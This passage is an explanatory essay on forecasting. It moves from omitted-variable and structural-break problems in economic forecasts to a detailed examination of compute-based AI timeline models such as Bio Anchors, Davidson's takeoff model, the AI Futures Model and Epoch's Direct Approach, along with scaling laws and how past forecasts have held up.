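In the past, z happened to follow x, so that z = cx. Substituting this gives y = (a + bc)x. A forecaster who knows only about x will fit a slope of a + bc and will match the past perfectly. The forecast error, meaning the actual outcome minus the forecast, is then:

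ax + bz − (a + bc)x = b(z − cx)

The error is zero for as long as z keeps following x.

In the invented town, the forecaster estimated that each additional thousand adults adds $4,000 to the average house price. Suppose the true effect is only $1,000 (a = 1). Prices also rise by $3,000 for every $1,000 increase in average yearly wages (b = 3), and in the past wages rose by $1,000 whenever the town gained a thousand adults (c = 1). The fitted slope is therefore 1 + 3 × 1 = 4. If the town then loses 10,000 adults, the forecaster predicts that the average house price will fall by $40,000.

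| Change in wages | Forecast change in price | Actual change in price | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −$10,000, following the old pattern | −$40,000 | −$40,000 | 0 |
| None | −$40,000 | −$10,000 | $30,000 |
| +$5,000 | −$40,000 | +$5,000 | $45,000 |

No amount of checking against the town's past would have revealed the problem, and adding wages to the equation would not have helped. If wages and population always moved together, the town's data cannot be used to separate their effects. The forecaster would need evidence from elsewhere, such as a town where wages rose while the population shrank. If b and c had opposite signs, the omitted force could also have hidden part of the driver's effect instead of exaggerating it.

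Brooks suggested a plausible third factor that could have moved both births and share prices around the baby boom. The Second World War may have reduced both, and the recovery then raised both. In the 1970s, oil shocks hurt share prices while births were falling for other reasons, including the contraceptive pill. A chart of population and share prices would show a close relation even if neither affected the other.

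An estimated effect that is too large for its supposed mechanism can be a sign that the model has left out another cause. Poterba's estimates implied that the rise in the share of people aged 40 to 64 between 1975 and 2000 should have lowered real Treasury bill rates by 6.5 percentage points. No such fall occurred, and theoretical models predicted changes of well under one point. Poterba concluded that the age measures might be reflecting the effect of something else.

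### When the relation changes

Meese and Rogoff pointed out that an omitted force can look like a structural break. If wages in the town stop following the population, c drops from 1 to 0 and the measured slope drops from 4 to 1. A forecaster who recorded only the number of adults and house prices would conclude that the effect of population had changed, although each adult and each dollar of wages affects prices as before.

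The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry have argued that large forecast failures come mainly from shifts in the average level of an outcome, and less often from changes in the slope. We can see why by writing a forecast like this:

forecast = average outcome + slope × (driver − average driver)

If the outcome's true average rises by 10 and the forecaster does not notice, every forecast is 10 too low. If the true slope changes from 2 to 3 instead, the error equals the driver's distance from its average. When the driver fluctuates around its average, positive and negative errors partly cancel out. They cancel less in long-range forecasts, because the drivers often move steadily in one direction. Once the driver is 20 units above its old average, the change in slope causes an error of 20.

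A shift in the average also helps explain why naive forecasts are hard to beat. Suppose the price-earnings ratio has averaged 15 for decades and then settles at 25. A model that expects half of any gap from the average to close within a year predicts a fall to 20. If the ratio stays at 25, the model makes the same wrong prediction the next year. A naive forecast of no change is wrong by 10 in the year of the shift and correct after that.

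Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism gives a reason to expect breaks when governments act on a fitted relation. Take a simple version of the Phillips curve:

inflation = expected inflation + 0.5 × (5% − unemployment rate)

As long as people expect 2% inflation, the data show a stable trade-off in which 3% unemployment goes with 3% inflation. A government may accept this trade-off and keep unemployment at 3%. Inflation is 3% at first. Then workers and firms come to expect 3% and set wages and prices accordingly, which raises inflation to 4%. Once they expect 4%, it rises to 5%. An equation fitted to the earlier period still predicts 3%, because people had no reason to change their expectations in those years.

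Lucas wrote about government policy, but people can change their behaviour for other reasons. Poterba projected the demand for shares from the ages of the population, much as Mankiw and Weil had done for housing. He cautioned that this method does not account for people saving more or less when they expect returns to change.

### Real links can fail these tests too

Statistical theory explains how a false link can arise, but it doesn't show that a particular link is false. An effective sample size of 3 is too small to establish a relation or rule one out. Ang and Maddaloni simulated data in which population ageing had a true effect on share returns, about as large as one of their estimates. A 5% test detected the effect only about 11% of the time with 99 years of data from one country, and 31% of the time with data from five countries.

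A forecaster who cannot get more historical data can sometimes test the mechanism directly. The predicted collapse in share prices depended on retired people selling their shares. Poterba used repeated surveys of American households to estimate how much people own at each age, allowing for differences between generations. Ownership rose steeply in people's thirties and forties but declined only gradually in retirement. He combined these figures with population projections and found that the demand for shares per person would rise until 2020 and then stay almost level until 2050.

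That evidence came from comparing many households, so it did not depend on the number of past baby booms, and it was available ten years before Liu and Spiegel's forecast. It was not conclusive, because the surveys left out the assets of traditional pension funds, which Poterba expected to shrink as the funds paid benefits to the baby boomers.

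## How AI timeline models turn compute into a date

AI forecasters have no past cases to fit, so they have based the link between compute and a milestone on facts about brains, test results and their own judgement. The roboticist Hans Moravec, an early forecaster, compared computers with the number of operations per second that a human brain performs. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), in 1988 he expected human-level AI in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Newer models are much more detailed, but they still estimate how much compute is enough and when someone will have it.

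### Bio Anchors: the requirement

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, usually called Bio Anchors, was about transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked how much compute it would take to train such an AI with 2020 methods, and when a developer could afford it. According to Epoch AI, she focused on compute because it has a standard unit and because many methods had succeeded only once researchers had enough of it.

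Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the requirement using six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. The anchor that requires the least compute is a human lifetime. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, it performs about 10²⁴ FLOP by the age of 32 (about 10⁹ seconds). Cotra raised this about a thousandfold, since human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones. She also reduced the probability of amounts that companies could already afford, because if one of those amounts were enough, a company would probably have built such a profitable system by then. Her median for this anchor was about 10²⁸ FLOP.

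The anchor that requires the most compute covers all of evolution. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor had a nervous system like a tiny worm's, performing 10⁴ FLOP a second, and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Over the 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Three of the anchors in between treat the AI as a neural network about as powerful as a brain:

training compute = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per data point × number of data points

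Cotra's central estimate for the first term was 10¹⁶, ten times her figure for the brain. She extrapolated the number of data points from existing AI models and got about 10¹³. The middle term is the horizon length, roughly how much experience the AI needs before it can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. The horizon might be a second for predicting the next word and months for learning to run a research project. With a horizon of 30,000 seconds, or about eight hours, the formula gives 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Cotra's median for horizons of about that length was ten times higher, probably because she multiplied probability distributions instead of single values.

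The genome anchor uses the same formula with a long horizon, but assumes the AI needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. This assumption greatly reduces the estimate of how much data the AI needs.

| Anchor | Median compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
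| Brain-sized network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor implies | not estimated | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's own probabilities, and she wrote that they depended on intuitions that differ from person to person. They affect the forecast less than the table's enormous range might suggest. Astral Codex Ten points out that the high and low anchors roughly cancel out, so using only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast.

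### Bio Anchors: the date

Cotra then projected what developers could afford. She expected someone to spend $1 billion on a single training run by 2025, about a thousand times the cost of the largest published run when she wrote. After that, spending would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She expected the price of computing to halve every 2.5 years. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that Cotra considered the price forecast her least robust, particularly after 2040.

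For algorithmic progress, she started from a study of image-recognition programs, in which the compute needed for a fixed score halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to between two and three and a half years, depending on the anchor, because researchers can directly optimize a program for a known test and she thought progress towards something as broad as transformative AI would be slower.

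The probability that a developer will have enough compute by a given year is the share of the requirement distribution that it could afford by then. Cotra calculated about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. She assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if even the evolution anchor was too low, so the probability could never exceed 90%.

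In 2020, GPT-3's training compute of 10²³ FLOP was about 12 orders of magnitude below the middle of Cotra's distribution, around 10³⁵. Dividing 12 by the number of orders of magnitude gained each year gives a simplified forecast of how many years it will take to close the gap.

According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and her successor Tom Davidson expected growth of 3.6× a year, and a later estimate from Epoch AI's data was 10.7× a year.

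| Growth in effective compute | Orders of magnitude a year | Years to close the gap | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× a year | 0.40 | 30.2 | 2050 |
| 3.6× a year | 0.56 | 21.6 | 2041 |
| 10.7× a year | 1.03 | 11.7 | 2031 |

The 2.5× row uses Cotra's long-run rates. Spending doubles every two years, which is growth of 1.41× a year. The price of computing halves every 2.5 years, so a dollar buys 1.32× as much each year. Algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years, which adds a factor of 1.26 to 1.41 a year. The product of the three is between 2.4× and 2.6× a year. The resulting date matches her published median partly by luck, because she expected faster growth before 2025 and slower growth once spending and algorithms neared their limits.

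Cotra extrapolated measurements of past hardware prices, training costs and the efficiency of a few image-recognition programs decades into the future. She also extrapolated data requirements from networks far smaller than a brain. She used her judgement to set the horizon length, the allowance for how AI compares with a brain and the weights on the anchors. She called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

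### Davidson: AI that speeds up AI research

In Bio Anchors, effective compute grows at rates that don't depend on what AI can already do. But an AI that writes code or helps design chips should speed up the research that makes the next AI better. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, the grant-making foundation where Cotra worked, released a report by Davidson that added this feedback.

Davidson's milestones are shares of all the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their value in 2020. He asked when AI could "readily" automate 20% and 100% of these tasks. "Readily" means that organizations could automate them profitably within a year. His best guess was that, with 2020 methods, AI would require 10³² FLOP to perform 20% of the tasks and 10³⁶ FLOP to perform all of them.

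The simulation repeats the same steps at short intervals. It calculates effective compute by multiplying the quality of algorithms, the computing that a dollar buys and the dollars spent on the largest training run. It uses effective compute to estimate the share of tasks that AI can do. It then calculates how much this speeds up research and economic growth, and updates algorithms, hardware and spending for the next round.

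If AI does a share f of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, so research speeds up by a factor of at least 1 ÷ (1 − f). AI may also do far more work on its tasks than people did. The extra gain depends on how much the remaining human tasks slow research, and under Davidson's best guess the maximum total speedup is 1 ÷ (1 − f)³. Automating half the tasks therefore makes research between two and eight times as fast, and automating three-quarters makes it between four and 64 times as fast. Diminishing returns reduce the gain over time. Davidson estimated from past data that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research yields about 1.25 doublings of efficiency, though he called one of the inputs "shaky".

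He first calculated how long it would take to cross the gap without help from AI. At about half an order of magnitude a year, a gap of four orders takes eight years to cross. Modeling human investment more fully, with more bottlenecks, lengthened the estimate to 12 years. Adding automation cut it to five. In 10,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges, the median was three years, partly because the typical gap in those runs was only 3.3 orders of magnitude.

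A wider gap can make full automation arrive earlier. Suppose full automation always requires 10³⁶ FLOP. Widening the gap from four orders of magnitude to six lowers the requirement for the 20% milestone from 10³² to 10³⁰ FLOP. AI then starts speeding up research sooner, which more than offsets the longer transition from 20% to 100%. When Davidson tried different values, narrowing the gap enough to shorten the transition by two years delayed full automation by about three years.

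The evidence for the gap is thin. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might close it, which suggests a gap of about five orders of magnitude. He also used the correlation between brain size and IQ in people, in which a brain 10% larger goes with about five more IQ points. "Extrapolating heroically", as he put it, he estimated that a brain ten times as large would add about 120 points, which suggests a gap of only one or two orders of magnitude. He considered anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

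Using Cotra's distribution of compute requirements, Davidson got a median of 2043 for full automation, ten years earlier than Bio Anchors. In his best-guess scenario, help from early AI systems accounted for about six years of the difference and faster growth in spending for about two. The spending path was also largely a judgement. He assumed that investors would "wake up" once AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks, and that the share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run would then triple each year until it reached a limit.

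Davidson therefore included a response that the driver itself sets off, which the forecasters of 1945 had left out. But no past economy has had AI doing half its research, so he had to estimate the strength of that response from economic theory and evidence he described as only weakly relevant.

### The AI Futures Model: coding first, then research judgement

The AI Futures Project published its model in December 2025 and revised it in mid-2026. Like Davidson's, the model lets AI speed up its own development, but it divides AI research into coding and "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from them. The main milestone for coding is the Automated Coder, an AI good enough that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools.

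At each point in time, effective compute determines how well AI can code and how good its research taste is. AI and human coders together determine how quickly the company can set up experiments. The number of experiments it can run also depends on how many chips it has for them, and research taste determines how much it learns from each one. These experiments lead to better software, which is multiplied by training compute to give the next level of effective compute.

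Once coding is automated, additional coding help speeds up research less and less because the company runs short of computing power for experiments. Further acceleration then depends mainly on improvements in research taste. The modellers estimated how fast taste improves from how quickly AI has moved from ordinary to top human performance on other measures, and weighed this against the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. With the parameter values that Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, considered most likely in December 2025, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last if only taste improved. In 38% of simulations, each doubling took less time than the last.

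The mid-2026 revision added training runs to the simulation, because a better training method doesn't improve a company's AI until the company trains a model with it. This delay makes very fast progress after the Automated Coder less likely. The modellers also clarified that their forecast assumes development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without governments or companies deliberately slowing it.

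### Three ways to place the Automated Coder

The model needs an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. The first version used the time horizon measured by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. A time horizon is usually the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI completes 50% of the time, but the modellers used an 80% success rate. (Cotra's horizon length is a different quantity, which describes training.) The modellers relate METR's measurements to effective compute, guess what time horizon an Automated Coder would have and extend the curve to that horizon.

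Suppose AI now has a time horizon of ten hours and an Automated Coder needs 640 hours, about four months of full-time work. The time horizon must then double six times. If each doubling takes 0.3 orders of magnitude of effective compute, the Automated Coder is 1.8 orders away. If the first takes 0.3 orders and each later one takes 10% less than the one before, the six doublings take only 1.4 orders. In this second case, the time horizon becomes infinite after three orders, because the shrinking steps never add up to more than that. The modellers prefer this kind of curve because they expect AI eventually to outperform people at tasks of any length. METR's measurements are the most systematic data available to the model, but nobody knows what time horizon is enough for an Automated Coder. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, wondered in December 2025 whether it was one month or 100 years.

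Since mid-2026 the modellers have given the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1× means no speedup, so they assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2×, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to 20×. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028.

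The full model uses today's uplift and its growth rate to calibrate how coding tasks become automated, then uses that calibration to calculate the compute requirement. The target is clearer than a time horizon, but the measurements are worse. In surveys of employees at the AI company Anthropic, reported uplift rose from 1.25× to 4× in seven months. A METR study found only 1.04× to 1.2×, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

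The remaining method uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI tests. If a forecaster guesses that an Automated Coder will arrive when revenue reaches 20 times today's level, the index has to rise by about 20 points. At the mid-2026 rate of about 15 points a year, that would take 16 months. Revenue is easy to count, but it depends on prices and on how much of its computing power a company uses to serve customers, as well as on capability. The modellers expected revenue growth to slow and used their judgement to adjust for this.

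Each forecaster runs the model with all three methods and takes a weighted mixture of the results. Kokotajlo found that the three methods gave nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But the methods aren't independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. He chose the uncertain inputs for all three, and the modellers acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views. The methods also share a projection of effective compute, so an error in it would tend to move all three dates in the same direction.

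The forecasters then adjust the result by hand. In December 2025, Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and possible data shortages. Kokotajlo moved his from 2029 to 2030.

### How far these are single-driver models

Bio Anchors has a single driver, effective compute, and one uncertain threshold. The later models have many more inputs, including research staff, chips for experiments and the returns to research, but most of these affect only how fast effective compute grows or where a milestone lies on its scale. The modellers use time horizon, uplift and revenue to decide how much effective compute a milestone requires, rather than as additional drivers.

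Martin's repair of the house price forecast had a similar structure. It added interest rates but kept population as the only driver. In the AI models, a factor can change the date only if the modellers connect it to effective compute or to a threshold. For example, the AI Futures Model has no separate input for training data. It is built on the implicit assumption that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms, so Lifland had to allow for a data shortage himself.

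Effective compute also differs from the drivers in the economic forecasts because researchers cannot measure it separately from capability, the outcome it is used to predict. To measure algorithmic progress, they have to choose a test of capability and measure how much less compute an AI now needs to reach the same score. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that most of the progress in most of its simulations comes from software, the part of effective compute that depends on the choice of test. A close historical fit between effective compute and capability is therefore weaker evidence than a fit between two quantities measured separately.

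## What training experiments can show that economic data cannot

An AI laboratory can train hundreds of models of different sizes while keeping the method and the data the same, but economists cannot rerun the American baby boom with fewer births. This is the strongest reason to think that AI forecasts might not fail as the economic ones did.

Training experiments address both suspected faults in single-driver forecasts. In the invented town, wages and population had always moved together, but a researcher who trains a larger model and changes nothing else knows that any difference in the result comes from size. Each training run also adds a new observation, while another year of population figures adds little new information.

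### What a scaling law is

Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss measures how badly a model predicts. To calculate it, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average over a large amount of text. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 14% (e⁻²).

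Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls as a power of model size, training data and compute, a relation known as a scaling law. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), doubling the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) lowers the loss by only about 5%, and halving the loss takes about 10,000 times as many parameters. But the relation is regular enough for a laboratory to use cheap small models to predict the loss of an expensive large one.

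Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D.

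The fit implied that developers were building models too large for the amount of data they used. To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later re-estimated the formula as 1.8172 + 482.01 ÷ N^0.3478 + 2085.43 ÷ D^0.3658, which gives:

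| | Parameters | Tokens | Extra loss from size | Extra loss from data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Hypothetical model | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.89 |

A hypothetical model trained with 100 times Chinchilla's compute would have a total loss only about 4% lower, but the part of the loss above E, the irreducible loss, would fall by more than half.

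Controlled experiments can still mislead. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement between this advice and their own results to a training setting that Kaplan's group had not adjusted to the length of each run. Besiroglu and colleagues found that Hoffmann's group had reported margins of error so narrow that achieving them would have required about 600,000 training runs. A member of Hoffmann's group confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. Both mistakes were found within about two years because other researchers could train more models or refit the same results.

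### How well forecasts of loss have held up

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early success in forecasting the result of a training run. Shortly after the run began, and without using any of its partial results, OpenAI very accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code. The prediction came from a scaling law fitted to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

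Some recent forecasts have been just as accurate. Marin's *About Delphi* reports a preregistered forecast that came within 0.2% of the final loss of a 10²³ FLOP run while using 300 times less compute than the run. In particle physics, *Predict before you train* (2026) forecast the losses of five models trained with up to 113 times as much compute as any in the fit, with errors of at most 0.66%. *Universal scaling law* (2026) extrapolated about 130-fold to a Microsoft model with 2.8 trillion parameters and came within 0.3% of its final loss, although the fit included three early measurements from that run.

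The choice of formula matters more as the extrapolation gets longer. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (Li and Maddison, 2026) showed that Hoffmann's formula fits the original data well as a whole, but predicts poorly when it is fitted to the runs that used less compute and tested on runs with 50 times more. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found that the formula explained over 99% of the variation within the range of its data. On the few runs well beyond that range, the formula missed by an average of 2.5% in one dataset and 5.2% in another. It treats the effects of size and data as independent, and adding one parameter to let them interact cut the errors to 2.3% and 0.7%.

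These errors are larger than the percentages suggest. At Chinchilla's scale, an error of 5% would be larger than the gain from 100 times more compute. Timeline models also use the law in reverse, to estimate the compute needed to reach a given loss, which magnifies errors. Under the corrected formula, if losses near Chinchilla's scale turn out 1% higher than predicted, a developer needs about twice as much compute to reach the predicted loss. For the hypothetical model, the same 1% error means using about four times as much compute.

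In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared separate estimates of a scaling law from very small models. The estimates agreed near the data but diverged when extrapolated, mainly because their values of E varied widely. The law did not show up when they tried only four combinations of training settings at each model size, and it became accurate only when they tried 256. Holding everything else fixed therefore takes a lot of work, because each size needs its own well-chosen settings.

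### From loss to test scores

A timeline model has to link loss to benchmark scores, scores to useful work, and useful work to a milestone. Researchers can study the first link by experiment. If the training data stay the same, models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities, whatever their size or design. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found this even when some models trained on repeated text and others on paraphrases. But this result does not show what score to expect at a loss that no model has reached yet.

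*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, scores were erratic, showed no trend, got worse, changed direction, or stayed flat and then jumped. Results also depended on the details of the experiment. On one test of common-sense questions, scores followed a clean trend in one group's experiments but changed direction in another's, although both groups trained models on the same collection of text.

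The 39% figure comes from one set of experiments and counts only scores that follow a simple curve, so it is not a general success rate for benchmark forecasts. Another test appeared to have no trend because the models' losses were too similar, much as a calm period hides the effect of unemployment on inflation. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) used a neural network to predict scores on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99%, 44% lower than that of a standard curve. This means the standard curve's average error was only about 3.6%, so scores can be roughly predictable even when the trend is irregular.

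OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems, using models with at most one thousandth of its compute. The forecasts were mostly accurate, but they left out the 15 hardest problems. The method also required every model, even the smallest, to solve each problem at least once in many attempts. A timeline milestone is usually something no current model can do even occasionally, so this method cannot forecast it.

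### Where experimental control ends

Developers usually change the training text, the methods and the further training after the initial run from one generation of AI to the next, so a new model differs from the old one in many ways at once. They can also train for a particular benchmark. OpenAI included some of the training questions for GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, in GPT-4's training data, and GPT-4 scored 92% on the test questions. A relation between loss and benchmark scores measured before developers targeted the benchmark may not hold afterwards. Lucas made a similar criticism of economic policy models.

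*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses thousands of results from existing models to estimate the highest scores developers can expect at each level of compute. These results cover a much wider range of models than one laboratory could train. But models with more compute also tend to be newer, with better data and methods, so a forecaster again has to deal with two causes that move together, as in the invented town.

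Useful work also depends on the people and companies that use AI. Researchers can run experiments on workers, but with less control than they have over a training run. METR's low estimate of coding uplift, for example, partly reflected who was willing to take part. Researchers have no observations of the last step, from useful work to a milestone such as transformative AI.

### The Direct Approach

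Epoch AI's Direct Approach uses a single calculation to get from a model's loss to a capability milestone. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) assume that an AI is at least as competent as a human expert if a trained judge cannot tell their work apart. Epoch applies this test to scientific papers because an AI that could write them convincingly might automate research.

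The loss above E measures how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge that a machine wrote the text. Starting from even odds, the judge needs about 2.2 units of evidence (the natural logarithm of 9) to become 90% confident. Chinchilla's loss is 0.157 above E, so the judge needs roughly 2.2 ÷ 0.157 = 14 tokens. Human judges overlook most of the clues, so the timeline model multiplies this number by a slowdown factor. With Epoch's median factor of 53, a person would need about 740 tokens.

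Epoch then chose how long a transformative AI should be able to fool a person, with a range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens and a midpoint of about 21,000. To reach that midpoint, the loss above E must fall to 2.2 × 53 ÷ 21,000 = 0.0055, about 1/28 of Chinchilla's. Under the corrected formula, this part of the loss falls slowly, in proportion to compute to the power −0.18, so reaching the midpoint would take about 140 million times Chinchilla's compute, or roughly 10³² FLOP.

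The exponent of 0.18 comes from training experiments, but the slowdown factor and the required length come from an internal poll at Epoch. Epoch called the slowdown "perhaps the most subjective" parameter. The poll's 70% range for it, 9.84 to 290, is enough to change the compute requirement by about eight orders of magnitude. Epoch also used its judgement to lower the requirement from 10³² FLOP to 10³⁰, since an AI might transform science before it can imitate scientists perfectly.

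Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* tested how much these choices matter, using a version of the model with a median date of 2033. Requiring the AI to fool a judge for ten times as long moved the median to 2057, and assuming people are only two to five times slower than an ideal judge moved it to 2076. In a related version of the model, replacing Hoffmann's coefficients with the corrected ones moved the median from 2054 to 2044. The polled numbers therefore affected the median more than a substantial error in the scaling law did.

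The calculation also assumes that E is exactly the unpredictability of human text. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated E with a standard error of 0.03, more than five times the gap of 0.0055 that the milestone allows. If models of this kind could never get closer than 0.03 to the true unpredictability of text, a person could always identify them after about 3,900 tokens, and no amount of compute would be enough to reach the milestone.

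Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledged in 2023 that nobody had tested their method empirically, and proposed an experiment to measure the slowdown. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a machine had written it. The result could replace one of the polled numbers with a measurement. A better compute forecast would still leave that number to polling, just as Meese and Rogoff's exchange rate models still failed when given the true future values of their drivers.

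### Capability is not a price

Unlike AI capability, house and share prices can reflect a predictable change before it happens. The failed forecasts of those prices are therefore weaker evidence against AI timeline models than the failed forecasts of unemployment and inflation.

However, investment in compute, unlike the number of 40-year-olds today, responds to expectations. Investors may pay for more chips after a convincing forecast of powerful AI, and stop after a disappointing AI model. Davidson's model includes a guess about when investors will "wake up". The Direct Approach extrapolates past growth in spending, which Epoch estimated at between 26% and 151% a year from 2015 to 2022.

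Suppose experiments have established beyond doubt that a milestone needs 1,000 times today's training compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, developers reach it in five years. If optimism raises growth to sixfold a year, they reach it in just under four. If investors lose confidence and spending stops growing, cheaper hardware might still add 40% a year, and reaching the milestone would take more than 20 years.

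## How compute-based AI forecasts have fared so far

Nobody can yet prove a compute-based forecast's date right or wrong, because the milestones, such as transformative AI or the automation of all cognitive work, have not arrived on any definition that forecasters share. People who call a forecast too slow are comparing it with what forecasters expect now. The inputs are easier to score, because we can compare the growth a forecaster assumed with later estimates of actual growth. Forecasters have erred in both directions on these inputs, but the largest error in a dated forecast made it too slow.

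Current expectations are also an unreliable standard for judging older forecasts, because they shift. In January 2026, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had a median of January 2035 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. By that measure, Bio Anchors' median of 2052 for a roughly similar milestone was 17 years too late. By November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put the chance of such AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, which made the unchanged Bio Anchors forecast look more than twenty years too late.

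### The 2018 compute trend

In *AI and Compute* (2018), OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. OpenAI thought the trend might well continue for a while, but it did not predict when any milestone would be reached.

OpenAI's chart showed compute doubling every 3.4 months, but the trend broke almost immediately. GPT-3 came out 31 months after AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program at the top of the chart. On that trend, GPT-3 should have used about 550 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, but it used only about twice as much. In Astral Codex Ten's figures, compute later grew 3.6-fold a year, compared with 11.5-fold on OpenAI's trend. Over eight years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 11,000.

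Money was the obvious limit on the trend. The computing a dollar could buy grew perhaps 1.3-fold a year, so spending on the largest training run had to grow almost ninefold a year to keep up. At that rate, the cost of the largest run would rise from $1 million to $1 billion in just over three years and reach $1 trillion in less than seven.

Extending this trend from AlphaGo Zero to 10³⁵ FLOP, the middle of Cotra's distribution for transformative AI, gives a date of about 2029, assuming no algorithmic progress. That date is close to many current forecasts, even though the compute projection behind it is badly wrong. Errors in a forecast's inputs can cancel out and produce a plausible date, so the inputs need separate scores.

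### What Bio Anchors got right and wrong

Open Philanthropy asked Cotra, one of its senior researchers, to write Bio Anchors, according to Scott Alexander's original review, *Biological Anchors*. In a 2026 post-mortem for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compared the forecast's inputs with later figures from Epoch AI. He too has a stake in the subject, because he co-wrote *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which described superhuman AI arriving decades before Cotra's median date.

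Alexander found that Cotra and Davidson came close on how fast spending would grow and how fast computing would get cheaper. Cotra expected a $1 billion training run by 2025. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5, a very large model from early that year, cost about $400 million to train, which is a small miss for a forecast that started from runs costing about $1 million. Both ignored the possibility that companies would also add compute by training each model for longer.

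The main mistake in "Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors" was underestimating algorithmic progress. The report assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch later estimated about 200%, a tripling.

Cotra started from a 2020 image-recognition study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They trained six programs dating from 2012 to 2019 until each performed as well as AlexNet, the earliest of the six. The 2019 program needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The compute required had therefore halved about five and a half times in seven years, or roughly once every 16 months, which is an efficiency gain of 68% a year.

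Cotra then lengthened the halving time to 2–3.5 years, which lowered the annual gain to 22–41%. Even the study's original rate was far below a tripling. On a logarithmic scale, that rate accounts for about 70% of the shortfall and her adjustment for the other 30%.

Her other evidence would not have made the estimate accurate. She cited optimization software, whose solving time had halved every 13 months, and a colleague's summary of a 2013 study of six fields, with halving times of 13 to 36 months. Even the fastest of these rates is a gain of only about 90% a year.

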